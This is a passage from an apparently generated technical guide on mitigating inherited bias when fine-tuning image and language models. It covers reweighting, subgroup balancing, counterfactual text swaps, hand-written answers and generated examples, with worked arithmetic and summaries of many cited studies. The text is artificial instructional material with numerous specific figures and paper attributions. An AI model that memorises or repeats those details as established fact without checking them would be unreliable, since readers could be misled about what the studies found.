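(40 + *x*) / (200 + *x*) = 0.30, so *x* = 20 / 0.7 ≈ 29.

Reaching 40% would take 67 new photographs, and reaching 50% would take 120. Adding only photographs of women with eye bags also raises the proportion of women in the set, so the deployer may want to add some photographs of men without eye bags.

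Reweighting reaches 30% without new photographs. The 40 women have to count as 60 and the 160 men as 140, which gives weights of 60 / 40 = 1.5 and 140 / 160 = 0.875. The table also gives weights for the people without eye bags, which keep each sex's total weight unchanged.

| | Women with eye bags | Men with eye bags | Women without | Men without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 40 | 160 | 160 | 40 |
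| Weight for a 30% level | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Weight for a 50% level | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 2.5 |

The last row removes the link between sex and eye bags completely. It follows from a general formula:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

For women with eye bags, this is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5.

Reweighting takes little effort, but it adds no information. At a weight of 2.5, the model still trains on the same 40 women and can memorise their faces. By a standard approximation from survey statistics, the 200 weighted photographs of people with eye bags carry only about as much information as 128 unweighted ones. Large networks can also fit every training example whatever its weight, in which case the weights may make little difference. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drops examples instead of reweighting them because earlier studies had found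 that dropping tends to work better. In the example, the deployer would reach 30% by dropping 67 of the men with eye bags.

Later evidence on reweighting is less favourable than Wang and Russakovsky's. *SWiFT* (2025) reports inconsistent results from full fine-tuning on reweighted data and concludes that reweighting alone can't make a model unlearn a strong spurious correlation.

Reweighting can also harm the group it is meant to protect. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets to find out when this happens. In one setting, a minority made up 20% of the people, and 13.5% of its members had a condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. With the weights above, the model missed 36.8% of the minority's cases instead of 30.7%, or about 82 more cases per 10,000 members. The difference in missed cases between the groups shrank, but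 about three-quarters of the reduction came from the minority's results getting worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

The weights make the condition look equally common in both groups. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, this shifts each group's predictions by

logit(overall rate) − logit(group's rate), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The overall rate here is 10.7%, so the minority's shift is −2.12 − (−1.86) = −0.26. The majority mostly determines the overall rate, so a small group's rate usually lies further from it and the group gets a larger shift. Collecting or deleting examples to reach the same proportions would distort the rates in the same way.

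If the minority group's recorded rate is too low because doctors miss cases, the same adjustment may correct that error. Ionescu and colleagues used accurate labels and conventional classifiers, including a small neural network, so the size of the effect may differ for a foundation model.

Reweighting is sensible for a first trial, or when the deployer can't get more data and the weights stay fairly close to 1. Collecting more data is better when a combination has only a handful of examples, or when the group was probably scarce in pretraining too, because the model then needs to see more of the variety within that group.

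### Raising the share of a scarce group

Wang and Russakovsky also tested whether fine-tuning can make up for what was missing from pretraining. They fine-tuned networks to recognise 15 kinds of household object with 128 photographs, 90% from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street, which covers homes across a wide range of countries and incomes. They tested the networks on Dollar Street, counting an answer as correct if the object was among the network's top five predictions.

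With a 10% Dollar Street share, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy, and one pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse collection, reached 13.1%. Raising the share to 20% took only about 13 more Dollar Street photographs and increased the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%. This was still low, but the added photographs helped more than switching to the more diverse pretrained model.

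The correction was less reliable across 12 pairs of face attributes, where each pretrained network had learned only one of the two. Raising the share of the missing attribute from 10% to 30% of the positive examples fully made up for the difference in 6 of the 12 pairs when the fine-tuning set had 128 images, and in 8 when it had 1,024.

Much larger pretraining sets have not closed the accuracy gap between poor and rich households in recognizing household objects. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) tested newer models on Dollar Street without fine-tuning. The largest model, trained on a dataset of 100 billion examples, was 34.1% accurate for the poorest households and 66.1% for the richest. This 32-point gap was almost the same with a dataset of 1 billion.

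More examples of a group don't always improve accuracy for that group, however. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) varied a group's share of the fine-tuning set from 0% to 100% in 11 steps, keeping the total size fixed, for many attributes in chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. In the X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning set contained only older patients or none. In the skin images, accuracy on one source of pictures fell by almost 10% when the set excluded that source.

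The researchers checked whether groups benefited more if they had been scarce in pretraining, or if the original model did badly on them. Neither explained the results consistently. A better predictor was how far apart the groups were in the model's internal features, among examples with the same label. They measured this with the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two groups' features have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is at most ε and only the final layer changes, then changing the groups' shares obeys

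change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

The limit is loose, since a distance of 0.05 still allows a change of 10 points. But the pattern also held under full fine-tuning, where the effects were larger. In two foundation models for radiology, balancing by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the type or angle of the X-ray raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

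A deployer that can read a model's embeddings can make the same comparison before paying for new data. Small samples make the distance look too large, so the deployer should also measure the distance between two random groups of the same sizes as a baseline. Alloula and colleagues changed each group's share of the data but kept the link between group and label the same. A small distance therefore suggests that equal group sizes won't matter much, but the deployer still has to deal with any spurious correlation between group and label.

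### Choosing the mix on validation data

A fine-tuning set with the same proportions as the population may be the wrong choice. If 80% of people with eye bags are men, a model can improve its average accuracy by relying on sex, and training on a representative set will reinforce this. A model that has already learned this link may need extra examples that counter it, such as women with eye bags. The test data should still match the people the product will serve.

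The practical approach is to try several mixes. The deployer sets aside a validation set with the natural proportions, decides how much accuracy it can give up, and fine-tunes a model at each of four or five correlation levels. Wang and Russakovsky trained each model five times to account for random variation between runs. In the eye-bags example, a deployer that couldn't accept any loss of AUC would choose 30%, while one that could accept a loss of 0.03 would choose 40%.

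Each group's error rates matter as well as the gap, since the gap can narrow because one group's results get worse. The size of the validation set also limits how finely a deployer can choose the proportions. With 100 negative examples per group and false positive rates near 20%, the standard error of the gap is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a gap of 0.46 from one of 0.05 but too large to choose between proportions of 35% and 37%. Alloula and colleagues also advise against recommending precise ratios. The best of several mixes will look a little better than it really is, so the chosen model needs a final test on data not used to choose it.

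### When balancing fails in principle

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, explain some failures of balancing through the causal relationships in the data. In the simplest case, the label causes the evidence, as a disease causes shadows on an X-ray, and the misleading cue is separate from both. They imitated this with images of handwritten digits in which a patch of coloured noise nearly always matched the label. Balancing raised accuracy for the worst-performing combination of label and colour from 38% to 84% on test images where the two were unrelated.

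They then changed the setup in three ways.

| Situation | Result after balancing | Suggested next step |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence causes the label (the text of a review determines whether readers find it helpful) | Worst-group accuracy rose from 9% to 40%, but accuracy on the training mix fell from 66% to 57% | Don't balance; penalise differences between groups during training |
| A second cue also goes with the label | Worst-group accuracy was 56%, against 65% overall | Balance the second cue as well |
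| One feature depends on both the label and the cue | Worst-group accuracy was 0%, against 67% overall | Penalise differences between groups with the same label |

The first row should concern anyone who trains a hiring tool on past decisions, because an application causes the decision. Suppose each of two groups has 100 experienced and 100 inexperienced applicants. Managers invited all the experienced applicants from Group A and half of the inexperienced ones. They invited half of the experienced applicants from Group B and none of the inexperienced ones. The deployer reweights the data so that half of each group is labeled "invite".

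| | Experienced, A | Experienced, B | Inexperienced, A | Inexperienced, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited in the original data | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Invited after reweighting | 100% | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Group and label are now unrelated, but Group A still has a 25-point advantage at each level of experience. Reweighting has also created a link between group and experience, with experienced people now carrying a third of the weight in Group A and two-thirds in Group B. Equal invitation rates hide the managers' bias because Group B now looks better qualified.

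For tasks like this, Schrouff and colleagues recommend training on the original data with a penalty that discourages the model from giving different outputs to different groups. In their test on reviews, the penalty worked less well on balanced data.

A deployer rarely knows the causes in advance but can run tests to narrow them down. Schrouff and colleagues did this for the task of classifying blond hair in CelebA. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still far below the overall 84%. A network pretrained on ImageNet raised it to 73% but did little to reduce the difference in error rates between the sexes, so poor features were probably not the main problem. They then trained on the original data with the penalty, which should have helped if a single feature had mixed up hair and sex. Worst-group accuracy fell to 15%, which suggests that the model was relying on some other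 attribute correlated with blond hair.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes an X-ray model that used a second cue, the presence of chest drains and ECG wires, to predict disease. Men and women had them in different proportions, and the model performed equally well for both sexes once researchers balanced the test images for these objects. A deployer that balanced only by sex could have missed the cause of the performance gap.

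### Balancing late in training

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 versions of CLIP to test whether the timing of balanced data matters. Each was trained on a billion image-text pairs. Some received balanced data first and ordinary data later, and others the reverse.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured two biases. Representation bias, the model's tendency to prefer "man" over "woman" for images that gave no evidence of either, depended mainly on the data the model had seen most recently. Balanced data in the last 10% of training largely corrected it. Association bias, the link between sex and occupation, changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. The researchers therefore recommend balancing the data from the start of training, which only the supplier can do.

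Even the encouraging result is of limited use to a deployer, because 10% of training in the study meant 100 million pairs. A small fine-tuning set may correct a general lean toward one group but leave many specific associations. However, the study tested general-purpose models, and a deployer that trains a model for one narrow task has fewer associations to correct.

The researchers also tried removing the links between sex and related objects, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because the data could not meet all the conditions at once. Balancing improved image classification but hurt performance at matching images with captions, because it removed many pictures of people. With better-quality data and SigLIP, a newer model of the same type, performance on both tasks improved slightly. On one set of faces, the largest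 difference between the sexes for any occupation fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points.

Google DeepMind later used the same filtering to pretrain a model with open weights. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that representation bias fell from 35.5% to 7.3% in one version, though another measure of disparity barely changed. The team also changed the training method, so the filtering may not explain the whole drop. Still, a deployer choosing an image model has reason to ask whether the supplier balanced its data.

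### When 64 examples are enough

A small fine-tuning set can work very well if its examples isolate the feature the model should use. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) showed this with the task of classifying hair as blond or not in CelebA. In that dataset, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men, so a model can easily learn to use sex as a cue. The researchers took 32 photographs of women and used image-editing software to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, so that only the hair differed within each pair.

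Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 images gave high overall accuracy and made its predictions depend much less on sex than fine-tuning on all of CelebA did. Networks without pretraining needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy. A simpler set of 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well than the edited pairs.

The researchers explain this with a linear model similar to the two-weight example of bias transfer, in which the pretrained weights determine only what the fine-tuning data do not. CLIP could already recognise hair in many settings, so it needed only a few examples to learn which feature mattered. Pretraining did not protect it from bias in the fine-tuning data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same for other pretrained models when the training data contained a misleading cue.

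Their set contained no men, so copying it is risky. If a model has already learned to link men with dark hair, fine-tuning on photographs of women alone may not remove that link. A deployer whose audit has found an inherited bias should include every affected group in the set. Hair colour is also easy to see and edit, and few judgements deployers care about are as simple.

Editing can produce many unusable images. *DDB* (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn dogs into cats, and had to discard 75% of the new cat pictures. In many of the originals, the dog was missing or too small to edit properly.

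### Several attributes at once

Most products affect people who differ in more than one way, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. The example in the table uses two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands, three dialects and a yes-or-no label.

| Attributes | Groups | Cells (group and label) | Average examples per cell in a set of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 4 | 256 |
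| Sex and race | 10 | 20 | 51 |
| Sex, race and age | 40 | 80 | 13 |
| Sex, race, age and dialect | 120 | 240 | 4 |

Real data are more uneven than these averages. Suppose a racial group makes up 5% of applicants, an age band 10% and women half, and 20% of applicants have the label "invite". If these traits and the label are unrelated, only one applicant in 2,000 is a woman from that racial group and age band with an "invite" label. A deployer would need about 60,000 applications to find 30 such applicants.

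One way to reduce the number of cells is to balance each attribute separately. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues set two conditions for each category: its share of the data should be close to a chosen target, and it should have almost no correlation with the label. With 11 categories across sex, race and age, that makes 22 conditions instead of 80 cells to fill. Their algorithm selects examples to meet these conditions but accepts small violations when the data can't satisfy them all.

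Separate balancing can miss a problem that affects only a combination of groups. In this example, each of the four groups has 100 applicants.

| | Men invited | Women invited | Total invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 20 | 100 of 200 |
| Black | 20 | 80 | 100 of 200 |
| Total invited | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The invitation rate is 50% for each sex and each race, but only 20% for White women and Black men. If a deployer can lawfully obtain the group labels, it should therefore count the examples in each cell for any pair of attributes where its audit found a gap, and balance those pairs directly. It can usually leave out attributes that showed no gap, since every extra condition makes the others harder to meet.

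Reweighting can't fill an empty cell, because a combination with no examples has nothing to weight. The deployer should first check whether the combination will occur in use. If it will, the best option is to search for a few dozen real examples of it. The deployer can also merge neighbouring categories, such as two age bands, but a broad category can hide differences within it. Alloula and colleagues note that their finding of no effect for a coarse split into White and non-White patients is weak evidence about finer groupings.

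Generated images are another option. *SAGE* (2026) generates examples of rare combinations and retrains only the model's final layer on them, which raised worst-group accuracy with little loss of average accuracy. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) instead trains a whole network on balanced generated images, then retrains only its final layer on real ones, because fine-tuning the whole network on biased real data could bring the bias back.

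Generated data also need the right proportions. When Ibrahim and colleagues kept the uneven patient mix in their generated scans, the result was worse than training on real scans alone, no matter how many real scans they used for fine-tuning.

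## Writing and generating balanced text examples

A deployer can balance photographs by choosing which ones to use, but choosing among existing texts may achieve little, as Steed and colleagues found with biographies. To change what a model learns from text, the deployer usually has to rewrite existing sentences, write new ones by hand, or have another model generate them.

### Swapping the group words

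Counterfactual data augmentation rewrites existing sentences. Suppose a hospital's staff feedback contains the sentence "The nurse finished her shift, and the surgeon thanked her."

1. A program compares each word with a list of gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother", and finds "her" twice.
2. It replaces each match with its partner, which gives "The nurse finished his shift, and the surgeon thanked him."
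3. If the sentence has a label, such as "positive feedback", the new version gets the same label.
4. The new version joins the original in the training set.

With both versions in the set, the nurse's sex no longer helps to predict the label or the rest of the sentence.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes some variants of the last step. Suppose "nurse" appears with female words in 90 sentences and with male words in 10. Keeping both the original and swapped versions of every sentence gives 100 of each. Training only on the swapped copies gives 10 female and 90 male, which reverses the association. Swapping a random half of the sentences gives about 50 of each and keeps the dataset the same size. Reversal may suit a model that starts with a strong bias, but it could push the model past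 balance and into the opposite bias.

### Swaps that go wrong

Swapping gendered words can produce ungrammatical sentences. "Her" can become "his" or "him", so a program that always replaces it with "his" will turn "the surgeon thanked her" into "the surgeon thanked his". Swapping is harder in languages such as French, where articles and adjectives agree with the noun and many nouns change their endings, so "un chanteur" (a male singer) becomes "une chanteuse". Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, argue that fixed word lists handle this badly, and they used a large model to supply the French wording instead.

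Swapping gendered words can produce a sentence that is grammatical but false. "Amelia Earhart was the first woman to fly solo across the Atlantic" becomes a claim that Earhart was the first man to do so. A deployer whose texts mention real people should leave sentences about them unchanged, or fine-tuning will teach the model factual errors while correcting its bias.

A program might replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" to change an applicant's apparent race, but names also suggest class and age. This matters less in training than in an audit, because both training copies have the same label and the model learns to ignore whatever differs between them. However, a short list of names gives the model no examples of people whose names combine these cues differently, such as a Black applicant with a name typical of wealthy families. Using many names per group, matched on class and age as far as possible,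 is safer.

The most serious errors occur when group membership affects the right answer. If a clinic's record reads "She is 58 and has never had a mammogram" and the label is "offer screening", the label should not stay the same when "she" is changed to "he". Similarly, a toxicity filter should treat "That's so gay" as an insult, but not "That's so straight". Lan and colleagues mention a milder case, which is that Christians are more likely than other people to be in a church. A model that has unlearned this is less accurate but no fairer.

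A word list can't determine which labels are still correct after a swap, so someone who knows the task has to decide. The deployer should drop the copies whose labels are now wrong. A reviewer can then read a random sample of the remaining copies. If a sample of 200 contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%.

### Having a larger model rewrite the swaps

Swapping can also make a model less fluent. Parihar and colleagues explain that swapped sentences contain word sequences that are rare in ordinary text, so training on them pulls the model away from the language it learned in pretraining. Their method, Context-CDA, first makes ordinary swaps in a collection of news commentary. The language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct then rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context to make it more natural.

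The researchers next remove sentences that may confuse the smaller model they want to correct. For each sentence, they sample several rephrasings and group those with the same meaning. They use the smaller model to calculate each group's total probability *p*, then average −log *p* over the groups. This average is called semantic entropy, and a high value indicates that the model is unsure what the sentence means. They drop the 30% of sentences with the highest values.

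They measured the results on two public tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) gives an example from StereoSet. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the model compares a stereotyped sentence ("He doesn't speak English"), an anti-stereotyped one ("He went to college and is a teacher") and an irrelevant one ("Dogs have funny tails"). The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates the stereotyped sentence more likely than the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 means no overall preference. The language score is the percentage in which it rates a meaningful sentence more likely than the irrelevant one. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences and a similar stereotype score.

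| Model and training | StereoSet stereotype score | StereoSet language score | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0 | 79.9 | 58.0 |
| BERT, plain swaps | 58.6 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.2 | 77.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swaps | 57.3 | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 75.3 | 50.8 |

A stereotype score near 50 means little without the language score. One older method in the same comparison gave BERT an almost perfect stereotype score of 49.2, but the model's language score was 50.3, about what random guessing would produce.

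Context-CDA mostly improves fluency. It recovered nearly all of the 11 points that BERT lost with plain swaps, but lowered the StereoSet stereotype score by less than a point more than plain swaps did. The gender part of StereoSet has only a few hundred items, so a difference that small could be chance. Parihar and colleagues write that their method beats plain swaps on every measure of this kind, but plain swaps brought GPT-2 slightly closer to 50 on CrowS-Pairs.

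Both tests measure associations, which are poor predictors of behaviour on a real task. When the researchers fine-tuned the corrected models for practical tasks, including predicting occupations from biographies, Context-CDA mostly did about as well as plain swaps. The largest model they corrected had about a billion weights, roughly ten times as many as the basic versions of BERT and GPT-2. The bias scores settled only after 75 to 85 passes through the data. The method covered only swaps between male and female.

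The filter also can't detect false statements. If a swap changes a sentence to describe Earhart as the first man to cross the Atlantic alone, a model that adds context may make the error more convincing. Parihar and colleagues suggest adding fact-checking and human review in the future, but a deployer should have both from the start.

### Uneven results across kinds of bias

In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies on larger models and more kinds of bias. One was a simple form of counterfactual augmentation, in which they trained each model on StereoSet sentences that contradict a stereotype. They tested the models on other StereoSet sentences and on CrowS-Pairs. The table shows the stereotype scores before and after training.

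| Model (number of weights) | Test | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | StereoSet | 65.6 → 63.7 | 61.4 → 48.4 | 62.6 → 51.7 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 59.2 → 59.5 | 62.4 → 50.3 | 72.4 → 65.7 |
| GPT-2 large (774 million) | StereoSet | 65.3 → 67.1 | 63.0 → 47.2 | 61.6 → 51.7 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 59.2 → 59.9 | 62.2 → 58.5 | 71.4 → 71.4 |
| Mistral-7B (7 billion) | StereoSet | 69.8 → 52.0 | 66.3 → 47.2 | 57.2 → 45.4 |
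| | CrowS-Pairs | 63.0 → 58.8 | 54.7 → 54.1 | 69.5 → 71.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (8 billion) | StereoSet | 75.3 → 69.1 | 65.2 → 54.1 | 64.7 → 55.7 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 60.3 → 40.1 | 59.1 → 55.4 | 74.3 → 51.4 |

On StereoSet, the training worked well for race and religion in every model, but it clearly reduced gender bias only in Mistral-7B. Success on one test didn't guarantee success on the other. Mistral's religion score fell below 50 on StereoSet and rose on CrowS-Pairs. Llama 3's gender score hardly improved on StereoSet but overshot by 10 points on CrowS-Pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that the tests define groups differently. StereoSet divides race by nationality and CrowS-Pairs by skin colour, so a model trained on sentences about nationalities may have learned little about Black and White people.

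Their own method, BiasUnlearn, trains the model to make stereotyped sentences less likely and the contradicting sentences more likely, while keeping its predictions for unrelated sentences close to the original. When the score for one kind of bias drops below 50, the two sets of sentences swap roles. This brought all 12 CrowS-Pairs scores within 3 points of 50, much better than the plain method. The StereoSet scores were also good but are weaker evidence, because the researchers used a development set to decide when to swap, and StereoSet's development set was also their final test.

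They also tried ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B on equal numbers of stereotyped and contradicting sentences. The model's overall score approached 50 more slowly than with BiasUnlearn and rarely fell below 50. They count this against the equal mix, but a deployer that can't monitor the score closely may prefer a method that rarely overshoots.

### Writing the desired answers by hand

A deployer can also write the answers it wants from scratch. Very few may be enough to change how a model writes, as Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion weights on 80 questions and answers.

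Solaiman and Dennison began by choosing eight sensitive categories, such as health, relationships and injustice, and wrote a short position on each. One was that the model should oppose unhealthy beauty standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 70 questions on broad subjects such as history and science, and 10 on categories where GPT-3 had done badly. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words, following outlines for the 10 difficult ones. The answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" explains that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. After a first round of tests, the researchers revised the set once.

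The researchers also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, because good writing of any kind might improve a model's answers. Three raters scored how well each answer matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The models trained on the 80 answers scored higher in every category, and the largest models improved most. Their automatic toxicity scores were also lower than those of the original models, with the control models' scores in between. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close match in the training set, so the models had learned more than a few stock replies.

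The training also replaced some stereotypes with others. Solaiman and Dennison had the models describe various groups and looked at the most common words. The words for women included "Independent" but also "Tomboy". For Muslims, the largest model's top word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", while some smaller models still produced "Terrorism" after training. The word for Jewish people became "Intelligence", which is kinder than the slurs it replaced but still a stereotype.

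PALMS doesn't balance groups against labels, and its ratings measure agreement with positions that Solaiman and Dennison wrote themselves. They acknowledge that these positions reflect American law and culture. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) objects that the process takes a lot of labour, time and money, and that its results depend on the values and experience of the engineers, writers and raters. A deployer that copies the method should have people from the affected groups help write the positions, and should test the finished model with both a paired audit and ratings.

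### Training a model to score two dialects alike

Suppliers now train their models on desired answers at a far larger scale before release, but the models can still show prejudice in judgements that don't mention a group. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in three models trained this way: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model.

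They used 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair has a tweet in African American English and a version in standard American English that a paid annotator wrote to express the same intent. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, either one tweet at a time or both side by side. For each trait, the researchers calculated Cohen's *d*:

*d* = average difference between the two scores in a pair / standard deviation of those differences.

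By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Before fine-tuning, the models generally gave the standard versions higher scores on positive traits and lower scores on negative ones. Most gaps grew when the tweets appeared side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's *d* values rose by about 52% on average. In one side-by-side example, a tweet beginning "He is upstairs right now" scored 2 for incoherence, while the version beginning "He up stairs right now" scored 5. The two also differ in spelling ("nite nite" for "night night") and punctuation, which may explain part of the gap.

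To correct Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers took the score the model had given each standard version on its own and used it as the target score for both versions. They trained the model with LoRA on 1,376 pairs, with 172 for validation and 173 for testing. Training took about an hour.

The paper reports the result inconsistently. The table compares the detailed results with the improvements listed in the introduction and the caption of the opening figure.

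| Trait | Gap when rated alone | Gap side by side | Improved, per introduction | Improved, per opening figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Grew | Grew | Yes | |
| Determination | Grew | Shrank | | Yes |
| Calmness | Not stated | Grew | Yes | |
| Politeness | Not stated | Grew | Yes | |
| Sophistication | Grew | Shrank | Yes | Yes |
| Articulation | Grew | Grew | Yes | |
| Aggression | Grew | Shrank | | |
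| Rudeness | Grew | Shrank | | |
| Laziness | Shrank | Grew | | |
| Stupidity | Not stated | Grew | | Yes |
| Unsophistication | Shrank | Grew | | Yes |
| Incoherence | Shrank | Grew | | Yes |

The detailed results also report that half of the traits improved when the model rated tweets alone. That fits the table only if calmness, politeness and stupidity improved too. If so, every gap that shrank in one setting grew in the other, including the four that shrank when the model saw two tweets side by side.

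Part of the confusion may come from the sign of *d*, which is usually positive for traits such as intelligence and negative for traits such as laziness. An increase in *d* therefore widens the gap for the first kind of trait and narrows it for the second. The results don't support the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning significantly reduced bias overall.

The comparison is even less certain because the model refused far less often after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused to rate 42% of the tweets in African American English and 39% of the standard versions when each was shown alone, often because it would not profile people. Afterwards it refused about 5% and 3%. The researchers left refusals out of the analysis, so the figures before and after training cover different tweets. The training also made the model more likely to judge people by how they write, which many deployers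 would consider a change for the worse.

The scores were also noisy. Llama was the least consistent of the three models on repeated prompts, and some of that noise went into the training targets. If the results come from the 173 test pairs, a *d* near zero has a standard error of about 0.08, so small changes could be due to chance.

The experiment's training examples showed one tweet at a time, so the model got no practice comparing two. A deployer whose product ranks candidates side by side probably needs training examples in that form, with each pair shown in both orders. The deployer should also count refusals by group and compare the model before and after training on the same inputs.

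### Generated examples and their own bias

When real examples are scarce, a deployer can generate them in any proportions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs of faces in *AIM-Fair*. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect smiles on 20,000 celebrity photographs in which most of the smiling people were the same sex. The model recognised 95% of smiling women but only 72% of smiling men. They then used Stable Diffusion to generate equal numbers of images of smiling and unsmiling men and women, and tried several ways of using the images.

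| Training | Accuracy for the worst group | Largest accuracy gap between the sexes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 71.5% | 23.8 |
| Real and balanced generated photographs together | 73.7% | 22.0 |
| Real photographs, with generated ones filling the gaps | 75.1% | 21.2 |
| Real photographs, then generated ones, final layer only | 77.4% | 17.5 |
| Real photographs, then generated ones, all weights | 82.7% | 6.8 |
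| Real photographs, then generated ones, selected weights | 84.2% | 6.1 |

Mixing real and generated images did little to reduce bias, even when it made the groups equal. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the visible differences between the two. A model may treat them as separate kinds and keep using its shortcut on the real images. Fine-tuning on the generated images afterwards worked much better, and overall accuracy fell by only about a point. For the last row, Zhao and colleagues updated only the weights that seemed to matter for fairness and were less affected by the difference between real and generated images.

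Ibrahim and colleagues used the reverse order for chest scans, putting balanced generated images before the real ones. Both orders worked, but neither study compared them, so a deployer should try both.

The quality of the generated images mattered as much as their proportions. In another test, the researchers trained models only on generated photographs, with the same number for each group. When they used a single plain prompt for each group, such as one for a portrait of a smiling man, accuracy for the worst group was 43.3% and the gap was 34.2 points. This was worse than training on the unbalanced real photographs. With 50 detailed prompts written by GPT-4, covering hair, eyes, facial features and head position, accuracy for the worst group rose to 78.5% and the gap fell to 7.9 points.

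Zhao and colleagues warn that plain prompts can produce stereotyped images that leave out some kinds of people and introduce new links with age or hairstyle. Their experiment can't distinguish stereotyping from a lack of variety, but in either case the problem wasn't visible from the counts, which were equal.

Generated text can also teach a stereotype, even when the set is balanced by sex and label. For example, if a deployer asks a model for 500 applications from women and 500 from men, the women's may contain more about teamwork and the men's more about leadership. It is safer to generate each application once without any group cue, then make two versions by adding a cue for each group. The deployer can also remove the names and pronouns and train a simple classifier to guess the group from the remaining words. If the classifier does much better than chance, the generator has probably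 written the groups differently.

### Does correcting one bias correct others?

Few deployers can write examples for every group, so it would help if a correction for one carried over to the rest. Lan and colleagues report some evidence that it does. They gave a model prompts that differed only in the person described, such as a young woman or a young man who often appears in a hospital, and trained it to predict the same next words for each. The training minimises

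loss = (1/*n*) Σ KL(*p*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *p̄*),

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the model's set of predictions for one version of the prompt, *p̄* is the average over all *n* versions, and KL measures how far the two are apart. The loss is zero when every version gets the same predictions.

Researchers trained five small English and French models on gender and race data only, then tested them on all nine categories of CrowS-Pairs. Of the 35 scores for categories outside the training, such as religion, age and disability, 26 moved closer to 50 and nine moved further away. For example, BERT's religion score went from 71.4 to 43.8, but its age score rose from 55.2 to 63.2.

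The improvement in the untrained categories looks like carry-over, but the trained categories improved no more reliably, with seven of their ten scores moving closer to 50. The training may have weakened the models' preferences in general, which would pull most scores towards 50 without correcting any particular stereotype. The models kept their performance on standard language tasks, so they were not just guessing. The smallest categories have only about 60 items, so their scores have a standard error of more than 6 points.

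Chand and colleagues reached a much less hopeful conclusion after testing ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They targeted one kind of bias at a time and used StereoSet to measure bias about gender, race, religion and profession. Reducing the targeted bias often made another worse or left the model less coherent. Their four methods were an anti-bias prompt, an edit to the weights and two edits to the activations. None involved fine-tuning on balanced data, so the study shows that side effects are a real risk but not how often balancing causes them. Its religion scores are also imprecise, since only 78 of the 2,123 test items concern religion.

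Liu and colleagues suggest that effects might spread in either direction because race and religion overlap in many places. A model may use some of the same features for both, so training that changes those features affects both biases. Even training on several kinds of bias at once doesn't guarantee equal progress. Kazi (2024), in *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT and GPT-3.5 on expanded versions of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and found that the tuned models handled racial bias well but still struggled with gender bias. A deployer that corrects for one attribute should therefore repeat its audit for the others, including those that showed no gap before training.

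## Training on the set without losing ability or adding bias

Once the deployer has a balanced set, they have to choose how much of the model to change, how quickly to change it, and what other data to train on. These choices affect how much inherited bias the training removes and how much useful ability the model loses.

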